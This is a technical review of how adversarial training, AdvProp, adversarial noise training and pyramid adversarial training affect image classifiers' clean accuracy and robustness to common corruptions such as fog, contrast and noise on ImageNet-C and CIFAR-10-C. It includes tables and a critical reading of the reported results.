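Rusak and colleagues tested other groups' adversarially trained networks on the public ImageNet-C files. The table gives their ResNet-50 results in percent. Both attacks change the images only faintly.

| Test | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.2 | 60.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\epsilon=0.001$ | 18.1 | 58.5 |
| $\ell_2$ attack, $\epsilon=0.12$ | 41.1 | 58.1 |
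| ImageNet-C | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet-C without noise | 42.3 | 32.0 |

Adversarial training protected the network against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which lowered the robust network's accuracy by 2 points and the ordinary network's by 57. But the training also lowered clean accuracy by 14.7 points. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary network kept 52% of its clean accuracy and the robust network kept 48%. If the robust network had also kept 52%, it would have scored 31.5%, so its lower clean accuracy explains about 7.7 points of the 10.1-point gap between the two networks.

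The robust network does well on ImageNet-C for a network with 60.5% clean accuracy. Its accuracies on the 15 corruptions imply an mCE of about 89. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the ordinary networks closest to it in clean accuracy (56.5% and 58.2%), have mCEs of 100 and 104. VGG-19 also has an mCE of 89, but its clean accuracy is 72.4%. The comparison is rough because these are older designs, and it gives little reason to choose the robust network over an ordinary ResNet-50.

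Fog and reduced contrast account for nearly half of the loss. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8% under fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% under reduced contrast. Average accuracy on the other 13 corruptions fell from 38.7% to 32.5%, although the robust network did better on frosted glass, pixelation, JPEG compression and, slightly, elastic distortion.

A deeper network showed a similar drop. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 35.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 45.0% for an ordinary one, and fog and contrast accounted for just over half of the difference. The adversarially trained network also had an extra denoising layer, so the ordinary ResNet-152 isn't a strictly matched baseline.

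Only one robust network beat its baseline, an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, each designed to fool the network on as many images as possible. It scored 22.2% on ImageNet-C, against 21.1% for the ordinary AlexNet. The gain came from the three noise corruptions. Without them, the robust network scored 23.1%, below the ordinary AlexNet's 23.9%.

### Smaller radii on CIFAR-10

Rusak and colleagues tested networks that had been built to resist attacks, and nobody had tuned their training radius for common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius. They trained a separate ResNet-18, a small network, from random parameters at each of a range of radii, using only adversarial images. They used single-step attacks at small radii and ten-step PGD at the largest, where single-step training can fail.

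Adversarial training in the $\ell_\infty$ norm raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from about 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7% at $\epsilon=1/255$, but lowered it to 73.8% at $\epsilon=8/255$, the usual radius for studying attacks. Someone who tested only the usual radius would conclude that adversarial training slightly harms corruption robustness. At 1/255, clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.3%.

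The $\ell_2$ norm worked slightly better, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 83.4% corruption accuracy at $\epsilon=0.1$. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about half a brightness level. The 1.5-point loss in clean accuracy is too large to be sampling error on 10,000 test images. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network is the better choice when more than about 15% of inputs are corrupted.

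The best radius varies between corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent after $\ell_2$ adversarial training, with ordinary training in the column for 0.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | **83.8** | 78.4 |
| Frosted glass | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | **81.5** | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | **90.2** | 86.7 | 81.5 |
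| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | **87.5** | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | **93.3** | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | **88.5** | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | **76.4** | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | **83.4** | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training needs a fairly large radius to help with noise, but it lowers accuracy on fog and contrast changes at every radius, including the smallest. Average accuracy across corruptions peaks at a radius in between. Part of the decline at large radii probably comes from lower clean accuracy. Brightness changes barely affect an ordinary network, yet accuracy on brightness-shifted images falls by 14 points between $\epsilon=0$ and $\epsilon=1$.

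The three noise corruptions also account for about two-thirds of the total gain at $\epsilon=0.1$, although they make up only a fifth of the benchmark. The average gain on the other 12 corruptions is 3.7 points. Kireev and colleagues state that adversarial training improved every type of corruption, but their own figures for ImageNet-C's four weather corruptions (snow, frost, fog and brightness) average about half a point lower than with ordinary training.

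Resemblance to noise doesn't fully explain the gain, since accuracy also rose by 11 to 21 points on images corrupted by frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression. The gain is also surprising because most of the corruptions change an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 to 13, at least ten times the training radius.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the adversarial search. Training with Gaussian noise in half of each batch gave 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.2% on clean images, about as good as adversarial training, but Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. The noise was also about 55 times as long as the adversarial perturbations, and Kireev and colleagues didn't test the proper control, random noise of length 0.1. They also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises a network whose loss changes steeply around each image and is nearly equivalent to adversarial training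 at very small radii. It reached only about 78% on CIFAR-10-C, so the search seems to help.

### Larger photographs

Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class and full-sized photographs, because trying many radii on all of ImageNet would have taken too much computation. Ordinary training gave 86.6% accuracy on clean images and 47.5% on corrupted ones. Adversarial training gave 86.5% and 47.7% with the best $\ell_\infty$ radius, and 86.3% and 48.4% with the best $\ell_2$ radius.

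The 0.3-point loss in clean accuracy with $\ell_2$ training amounts to 15 of the 5,000 test photographs. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 10% of the photographs, the 95% margin for the difference is about 0.9 points. The result is therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of just over 1 point.

The 0.9-point gain on corrupted images has a smaller sampling error because it averages over 75 corrupted versions of each image. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Kireev and colleagues repeated only one experiment, on CIFAR-10, where corruption accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three seeds. If runs on ImageNet-100 vary as little, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The gain from $\ell_2$ training would then probably be real, but the 0.2-point gain from $\ell_\infty$ training would be indistinguishable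 from chance.

Even the $\ell_2$ gain is limited to more severe corruption. At the mildest severity, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.1%, while at the highest it rose from 25.4% to 27.9%. On other kinds of unfamiliar image, accuracy rose from 16.6% to 17.7% for repainted photographs (Stylized ImageNet), stayed at 33.2% for ImageNet-R and fell slightly for ImageNet-A.

Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could have overfit the choice to those corruptions. To check, they chose again using ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions. The best radius stayed the same in five of six cases, and in the sixth the radius changed but the test score did not. They acknowledge that the extra corruptions come from the same categories as the test corruptions, so the check rules out overfitting to particular corruptions but not to those categories.

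### RLAT and AugMix

The $\ell_2$ distance is a poor guide to how badly a corruption damages an image. Fog and brightness changes have similar $\ell_2$ sizes, but fog causes many more errors. For elastic distortion, the average distance from the clean image even shrinks as the severity rises, from 7.4 to 4.8. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the signals that two images produce inside a trained network:

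$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\big\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, and $\alpha_l$ is the weight given to that layer.

An adversary limited by this distance has to find an image whose signals stay close to the original's in every chosen layer. Each step of that search is expensive. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) drops the requirement that such an image exists, and perturbs the layers directly. If the network applies the functions $g_1,\dots,g_L$ in turn, the attack is

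$$\max_{\|\delta_l\|_2\le\epsilon_l}\ L\Big(g_L\big(\cdots g_2(g_1(x+\delta_1)+\delta_2)\cdots+\delta_L\big),\,y\Big).$$

RLAT computes a gradient for every $\delta_l$ with one forward and one backward pass. It then moves each $\delta_l$ to its limit in the direction of its gradient and updates the parameters on the perturbed signals. Text methods make a similar compromise when they perturb embeddings into vectors that correspond to no word.

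Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, 1.3 with ordinary adversarial training, 0.8 with clean images and 9.4 with Fast PAT, an earlier method that follows the LPIPS limit more closely.

Kireev and colleagues also combined RLAT with AugMix, which has an optional penalty when the model's predictions differ across edits of the same image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy, in percent.

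| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 / 74.6 | 86.6 / 47.5 |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 / 84.1 | 86.5 / 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 / 86.6 | 86.7 / 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8 / 88.5 | 86.8 / 54.8 |
| AugMix with penalty | 95.0 / 88.6 | 88.4 / 59.3 |
| AugMix with penalty and RLAT | 94.8 / 89.6 | 87.1 / 61.1 |

On its own, RLAT is only slightly better than $\ell_2$ training on corrupted images. On ImageNet-100 it gains 1.3 points over ordinary training, and unlike $\ell_2$ training it helps at every severity. AugMix beats every purely adversarial method on both datasets and keeps clean accuracy about the same as ordinary training, so it is the better choice when only common corruptions matter.

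Adding RLAT to AugMix still improves corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100. Without the penalty, the gain is 2.5 points and clean accuracy doesn't fall. With the penalty, the gain is 1.8 points, but clean accuracy falls by 1.3. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with plain $\ell_2$ adversarial training reached 88.3%, almost the same as with RLAT, so the perceptual distance isn't essential to the combination.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

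The most developed explanation concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) propose that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies. The network then becomes more robust to damage to fine detail, such as noise and blur, and less robust to fog and reduced contrast, which mostly alter low frequencies.

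They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images:

$$\tilde X=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a pattern of a single frequency with length 1, $v$ sets its strength and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did much better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest. When they used noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* is a later paper that summarises this work (2023) and credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings from 2019.

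For each corruption $C$, Yin and colleagues also measured what share of the change is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where $H$ removes the low frequencies. Adversarial training tended to help more on corruptions with a larger share.

Their most useful control was an ordinarily trained network with a filter in front of it to remove high frequencies. It showed much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training. The table compares it with three adversarially trained networks. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training in the same study.

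| Test images | Filter, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, CIFAR-10 (Yin and colleagues) | Adversarial, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ $\epsilon=0.1$ (Kireev and colleagues) | Adversarial ResNet-50, ImageNet (Rusak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −3.9 | −9.0 | −1.5 | −14.7 |
| Noise, average of three | +5.7 | +13.7 | +28.8 | −9.4 |
| Blur, average of four | +12.9 | +6.1 | +8.4 | −6.6 |
| Pixelation | +18.4 | +12.1 | +13.2 | +8.6 |
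| Fog | −8.1 | −17.3 | −11.0 | −40.0 |
| Contrast | −13.1 | −5.3 | −12.9 | −31.3 |

(Yin and colleagues used speckle noise instead of Gaussian noise.)

The explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results well. On ImageNet, it correctly predicts that fog and contrast are the worst cases, but it also predicts gains on noise and blur, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost accuracy. The model's large loss of clean accuracy may have outweighed any benefit from ignoring fine detail. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments can't show whether it did, because they covered training with Gaussian noise and filtering but not adversarial training.

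Frequency may also explain why clean accuracy falls. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people, and the networks still classified about 50% of test images correctly. A network that learns to ignore this detail therefore loses useful information about the class. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also notes that removing high-frequency features from a model lowers clean accuracy considerably. These features resemble the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' construction, which help on clean inputs but are easy for an attacker to reverse.

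An experiment by Yin and colleagues counts against a simple version of the account. They trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore than high ones because most of the information in natural images is at low frequencies.

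Another possibility is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixel values, leaving real features about as faint as the perturbations that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. This would explain why training on fog-like noise, which doesn't shrink those differences, failed to help. It would also fit the steady decline on both corruptions as the radius grows. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the frequency account.

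The CIFAR-10 results also show that the choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network raised average corruption accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but its mCE rose from 100 to 108, which is worse. Their mCE divides by the ordinary network's errors instead of AlexNet's. The ordinary network had an error rate of only 5% on brightness changes, so an increase to 13% counts as a corruption error of 255. The large gains on noise don't offset this, because they are divided by the ordinary network's high error rate on noise.

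### Adversarial logit pairing

An early result had suggested that adversarial training could help with ordinary image damage. Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method, penalizes a network for giving different output scores to a clean image and its adversarial version. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 fine-tuned this way on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of smaller images.

Their test was Tiny ImageNet-P, which measures whether predictions stay the same through a sequence of slightly changing images, for example as a photograph tilts or gets brighter. For successive frames $x_{j-1}$ and $x_j$, the flip probability is

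$$\text{FP}=\mathbb{P}\big(f(x_j)\ne f(x_{j-1})\big).$$

Logit pairing reduced the average flip probability by 41% relative to the baseline. It also reduced changes in the ranking of the network's top five predictions by 40%.

Rusak and colleagues cite this as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, but the published figures measure stability, not accuracy. A network that gave every image the same label would have a flip probability of zero. We would need accuracy on both clean and corrupted images to tell whether the method improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

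Engstrom and colleagues had meanwhile broken the defence with stronger attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich knew this but argued that the method was still worth studying because it made predictions more stable under everyday changes, even though it gave little protection against an adversary. A model can therefore become more stable under mild changes without becoming much more resistant to attack, which is another reason to measure each directly.

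### Whether larger networks lose less

Nakkiran proposed that networks lose accuracy because they are too small to represent a robust classifier. If so, larger networks should lose less, but there was little sign of this in the networks Rusak and colleagues tested. Adversarial training was associated with a loss of 10.1 points on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 and 10.0 for ResNet-152. The robust ResNet-152 scored 35.0%, which was 5.9 points higher than the robust ResNet-50 but lower than an ordinary ResNet-50. Different groups trained the two robust networks with different methods, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

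Kireev and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, where they retuned the radius for a much wider network, WRN-28-10. With ordinary training, its corruption accuracy was 75.6%, only a point higher than ResNet-18's. With $\ell_2$ adversarial training it was 85.5%, a gain of 9.9 points, compared with 8.8 for ResNet-18. RLAT reached 85.9%. Greater width thus made adversarial training slightly more effective against corruptions, but Kireev and colleagues don't report the wide network's clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether the loss in clean accuracy also shrank.

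Neither comparison varied the amount of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues predict that more data would reduce the loss in clean accuracy, and their CIFAR-10 experiments support this, so a large network trained on far more images could behave differently from the networks in these comparisons. Testing that on ImageNet-C would require comparing it with a normally trained network of the same size that used the same extra images.

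## Experiments on image classifiers trained on clean and perturbed images together

Image classifiers trained on clean and perturbed images together can keep or improve their clean accuracy. Three such methods, AdvProp, adversarial noise training and pyramid adversarial training, also improve ImageNet-C scores. All three use perturbed images mainly as extra training data, and there is little evidence that the trained networks resist attacks.

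### How AdvProp works

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on an objective that weights the clean and adversarial losses equally. Earlier attempts at this on ImageNet had reduced clean accuracy.

Xie and colleagues blame batch normalisation. During training, each batch normalisation layer normalises its inputs using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the current batch, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Clean and adversarial images produce layer inputs with different means and standard deviations, so when a batch contains both, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ don't accurately describe either kind.

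AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack them with PGD, using the network with its auxiliary layers.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main layers and compute their loss.
3. Run the adversarial images through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss.
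4. Add the two losses and update the parameters. Both kinds of image share all the weights outside the normalisation layers.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

### Results by network size

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of image networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. They tried $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radii from 1/255 to 4/255 and reported the best clean accuracy for each network.

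| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, AdvProp | mCE, ordinary | mCE, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 62.9 | 57.8 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 62.3 | 56.2 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.6 | 53.6 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 59.4 | 52.9 |

AdvProp improved clean accuracy and mCE for every network. B7 gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy, and its mCE fell by 6.5 points. These gains match the paper's abstract and results tables, but its introduction gives 0.8 and 9.0.

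The smaller networks' gains in clean accuracy are less certain, because they are about the size of the sampling error and because Xie and colleagues chose the best of four radii on the same images they used to measure accuracy. With the radius fixed at 4/255, B0 lost 0.2 points and B1 and B2 gained nothing. B7 gained at least 0.5 points at every radius.

Some of the improvement in mCE may come from AdvProp making the large networks better at handling small images. The larger EfficientNets normally take larger images, but Xie and colleagues ran every network on ImageNet-C at 224 by 224 pixels. The ordinary B5 has a worse mCE than the ordinary B4 despite its higher clean accuracy, which suggests that the smaller images hurt it.

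Xie and colleagues trained all these networks with AutoAugment, whose brightness and contrast edits overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. The ordinary networks had the same advantage, so AutoAugment alone can't explain the 6.5-point improvement. But the overlap makes B7's mCE of 52.9 hard to compare with scores for methods like AugMix that avoid those edits. It also undermines the paper's claim that this was the best result for a model not trained on the test corruptions.

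AdvProp also raised B7's clean accuracy without AutoAugment, from 84.0% to 84.9%. AutoAugment alone raised it to 84.5%.

### Training only on adversarial images

These gains depend on clean images. When Xie and colleagues trained B3 only on adversarial images, perturbed within a radius of 4/255, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

Xie and colleagues recovered most of this loss by training on adversarial images for the first 175 passes through the data and on clean images after that, which reverses the usual order in adversarial fine-tuning. B3 reached 81.5%, just below ordinary training, and B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above it. They suspected that the clean phase partly overwrote what the network had learned from adversarial images, which is why AdvProp trains on both kinds of image throughout.

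### How much separate normalisation contributes

To isolate the effect of the auxiliary layers, Xie and colleagues also trained networks on clean and adversarial images with a single set of normalisation layers. The table gives clean accuracy in percent at a perturbation radius of 4/255. Some of the values are calculated from the differences they report.

| Network | Ordinary | Mixed images, shared normalisation | Mixed images, separate normalisation (AdvProp) |
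|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |

Separate normalisation much improved the ResNets' clean accuracy, turning a 3.2-point loss into a 0.4-point gain for ResNet-50. B7 had already gained 0.6 points from mixing the images with shared normalisation, and separate normalisation raised that gain only to 0.7.

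Separate normalisation mattered more for B7 than for B6 on corrupted images. B7's mCE was 59.4 with ordinary training, 56.0 with shared normalisation and 52.9 with AdvProp, so about half of the improvement came from the separate layers, compared with about a third for B6.

These results are better evidence about the effect of network size than the comparisons of networks trained only on adversarial images. With shared normalisation, the change in clean accuracy went from −1.1 points for B0 to +0.6 for B7, and the ResNets' drop in clean accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 1.4 as they got deeper. This fits Nakkiran's proposal that small networks lack the capacity to be both robust and accurate. However, ResNet-200 still lost accuracy, so network design seems to matter as well as size.

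The reason separate normalisation helps is less clear. Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit to more accurate values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by Chen and colleagues suggesting that separate values of the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ matter more. If so, the auxiliary layers may help mainly by letting the network process the two kinds of image differently.

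Separate layers can also help with images that aren't adversarial. Xie and colleagues added a third set so that AutoAugment images no longer shared layers with unedited ones. B0's clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, but B7's didn't change.

Xie and colleagues tried three versions of the attack, which gave almost the same clean accuracy. They didn't test random noise with its own normalisation layers, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the adversarial search itself contributes. Separate normalisation also isn't always necessary for corruption robustness, since Kireev and colleagues found that plain adversarial training at a small radius did nearly as well as AdvProp on corrupted images.

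### Replication on ResNet-50 and the cost of training

AdvProp is expensive. If each attack takes $K$ steps and the dataset has $N$ images, one pass through the data costs

$$N+KN+N=(K+2)N$$

forward and backward passes, for the clean images, the attacks and the adversarial images respectively. With the usual five steps, this is seven times the cost of ordinary training.

Mei and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and looked for a version that needs less compute. Their Fast AdvProp makes adversarial versions of only 20% of the images, with a single attack step. It reuses the attack's backward pass to update the network's parameters, and shortens training from 105 passes through the data to 87 so that total compute matches ordinary training.

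| Training | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3 | 77.5 | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five steps, shortened training | 1 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one step, shortened training | 1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 56.4 |

Mei and colleagues label the last column mCE, but the figures look like average error rates. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average error of about 58% to 61% and an mCE of about 77. If the figures are average errors, the 6.5-point reduction from full AdvProp corresponds to roughly 8 points of mCE.

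The replication supports the original result but is not fully independent, because Xie and Yuille worked on both papers. A separate group, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, also trained a ResNet-50 with AdvProp's separate normalisation in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022). The model's clean accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.4% and its mCE fell from 74.9 to 66.9. The improvement on corrupted images is similar in size in both studies.

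Fast AdvProp keeps only about a third of the improvement on ImageNet-C. Its 0.3-point gain in clean accuracy is close to the sampling error, and ResNet-101 showed no clean gain. The method's main benefit is a modest improvement in corruption robustness without extra training compute.

Training with the one-step attack gave the highest clean accuracy, while training with the five-step attack gave the lowest error on corrupted images. The best settings for each score may differ, even when a method improves both.

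Mei and colleagues matched computation by shortening AdvProp rather than lengthening ordinary training, so their table can't show whether an ordinary ResNet-50 would also improve with seven times as much computation.

### Adversarial noise training

Rusak and colleagues used a different kind of adversary, which learns a distribution of noise instead of a perturbation for each image. A small neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into a noise pattern $\delta$. If $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters and $p_\phi$ for the distribution of its patterns, training solves

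$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon.$$

The generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can't target features of a particular photograph and can only learn noise that harms the classifier on average. To compensate, the method uses noise much stronger than a typical adversarial perturbation. In one version, $\epsilon$ is 70, more than 11 times the length of a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255.

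Adversarial noise training fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier generators so that the classifier can still handle it. Without the earlier generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower. Rusak and colleagues also restarted the generator from scratch several times per pass through the data, because it could otherwise get stuck producing one type of noise.

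The experiments used two noise generators. One draws the noise for each pixel independently, and the other can create patterns of up to 3 by 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, tuned strength | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
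| Adversarial noise, 3 by 3 patterns | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

With 3 by 3 patterns, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 11.2 points and clean accuracy didn't change. About two-thirds of the gain came from the three noise corruptions, where average accuracy rose from 27% to 64%.

Rusak and colleagues argue that the version with 3 by 3 patterns doesn't overfit to ImageNet-C's noise corruptions because the patterns differ enough from them. The results give little support for this. The version with independent pixels, which they agree does overfit, reached 65% on the noise corruptions, almost the same as the version with patterns.

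The network trained with Gaussian noise is the best baseline here, because it also had extra fine-tuning on batches in which half the images were clean. Compared with that network, adversarial noise with 3 by 3 patterns gained 1.0 point on the whole benchmark but lost 0.1 points on the corruptions other than noise. Independent adversarial noise gained 1.7 points on the whole benchmark and 0.6 points on the corruptions other than noise. So most of the improvement over ordinary training came from adding strong noise of any kind, and the adversarial search added little.

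Searching for adversarial noise helped much more against noise itself. For each image, Rusak and colleagues measured how much Gaussian noise made the classifier fail. The median length of the noise vector was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after training with Gaussian noise and 137 after training with independent adversarial noise.

Neither kind of noise training caused the severe losses on fog and contrast seen in the ResNet-50 trained only on adversarial images. With 3 by 3 adversarial noise, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% under fog and rose from 39% to 41% under reduced contrast. The clean images that made up half of each batch may explain the difference, but the type of perturbation was also different.

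On corruptions other than noise, AugMix does better than either version of adversarial noise training, and it also has higher clean accuracy. Adding repainted photographs to adversarial noise training closed the gap on these corruptions, with 50.6% accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy to 74.1%.

### Pyramid adversarial training

AdvProp can't be applied directly to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and have no batch normalisation. Herrmann and colleagues instead changed the perturbation. They wanted an attack that could alter an image substantially without hiding the object, so they added up perturbations at several scales:

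$$\delta=\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}}m_s\,\delta_s,\qquad \|\delta_s\|_\infty\le\frac{6}{255}.$$

$\delta_{32}$ changes every pixel in a 32 by 32 square by the same amount, $\delta_{16}$ does the same for 16 by 16 squares, and $\delta_1$ changes each pixel separately. The multipliers $m_s$ are 20, 10 and 1, so the attack can shift the brightness of a large square by up to 120 levels out of 255 but can shift pixels individually by only 6. The training objective combines clean and adversarial losses, as in AdvProp.

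They compared this attack with an ordinary pixel attack and with random versions of both. Every network in the table is a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, trained on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Perturbation | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 52.5 |
| Random, pixels | 79.7 | 52.8 |
| Random, pyramid | 80.1 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.4 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, pyramid | 81.7 | 45.0 |

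Pyramid training improved clean accuracy by 1.8 points and mCE by 7.5. (The abstract's figure of 1.82 points matches a version fine-tuned on larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels the gain was 1.79.)

The random controls make this some of the strongest evidence that an adversarial search can improve both scores. Shifting the brightness of large squares looks somewhat like ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, but random shifts of this kind didn't improve mCE, so resemblance to the test corruptions is less likely to explain the gain. Extra training time is also an unlikely explanation, because Herrmann and colleagues report that ViT-B/16 did not improve when trained for longer without the attack.

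The gains from pyramid training appeared only when each clean image and its adversarial version used the same dropout pattern. The usual practice is to apply dropout to clean images but not to adversarial ones. Compared with ordinary training, pyramid training with that setup lowered clean accuracy to 79.4% and worsened mCE to 54.7.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that without matched dropout, the adversarial images update the whole network while the clean ones update only parts of it, which favours adversarial accuracy over clean accuracy. Treating the two kinds of image alike helped in their experiments, although AdvProp had improved results by treating them differently. Avoiding a loss of clean accuracy therefore does not always require separate processing.

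Pyramid perturbations were also more reliable than pixel perturbations across architectures. On MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, the pixel attack lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 77.2% and improved mCE by less than a point. The pyramid attack raised clean accuracy to 79.3% and improved mCE from 58.5 to 52.9. On ResNet-50, with separate normalisation, the two attacks gave nearly equal results.

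The effect on clean accuracy also depended on network size and augmentation (random image edits). In ViT-Ti/16, a very small transformer, pixel perturbations raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points with mild augmentation but lowered it by 1.5 points with stronger augmentation. Pyramid perturbations raised it in both cases.

### A smaller gain on a well-tuned transformer

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, repeated pyramid training on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16. With only cropping and mirroring as augmentation, the five-step version raised clean accuracy from 72.9% to 74.2%. With strong augmentation, the gain was only 0.26 points, from about 79.8% to 80.1%, and training took seven times as long. The baseline with strong augmentation was about as accurate as the larger ViT-B/16 of Herrmann and colleagues. The 1.8-point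 clean gain that Herrmann and colleagues reported may therefore partly reflect a baseline with room for improvement, though the difference in network size could also explain it.

The improvement on corrupted images held up better. Error on ImageNet-C fell from 42.2% to 38.8% with the five-step attack. (Chiang and colleagues also call this figure mCE, but it is probably average error, since the ViT-B/16 with almost the same clean accuracy had an mCE of 52.5.)

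To reduce computation, they learned a single pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset and updated it with gradients that training already computes. This took about twice as long as ordinary training. Clean accuracy reached 80.3%, and error on ImageNet-C fell to 41.0%, a drop about a third as large as the full method's. With a larger radius, the error fell to 40.4%, still higher than with the full method.

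Two further tests by Chiang and colleagues show that the gain in clean accuracy depended on both the clean loss and the pyramid. When they removed the clean loss, accuracy dropped to 78.1%, 1.8 points below ordinary training. When they kept the clean loss but replaced the pyramid with a shared pixel perturbation, accuracy was slightly below the baseline at every radius they report.

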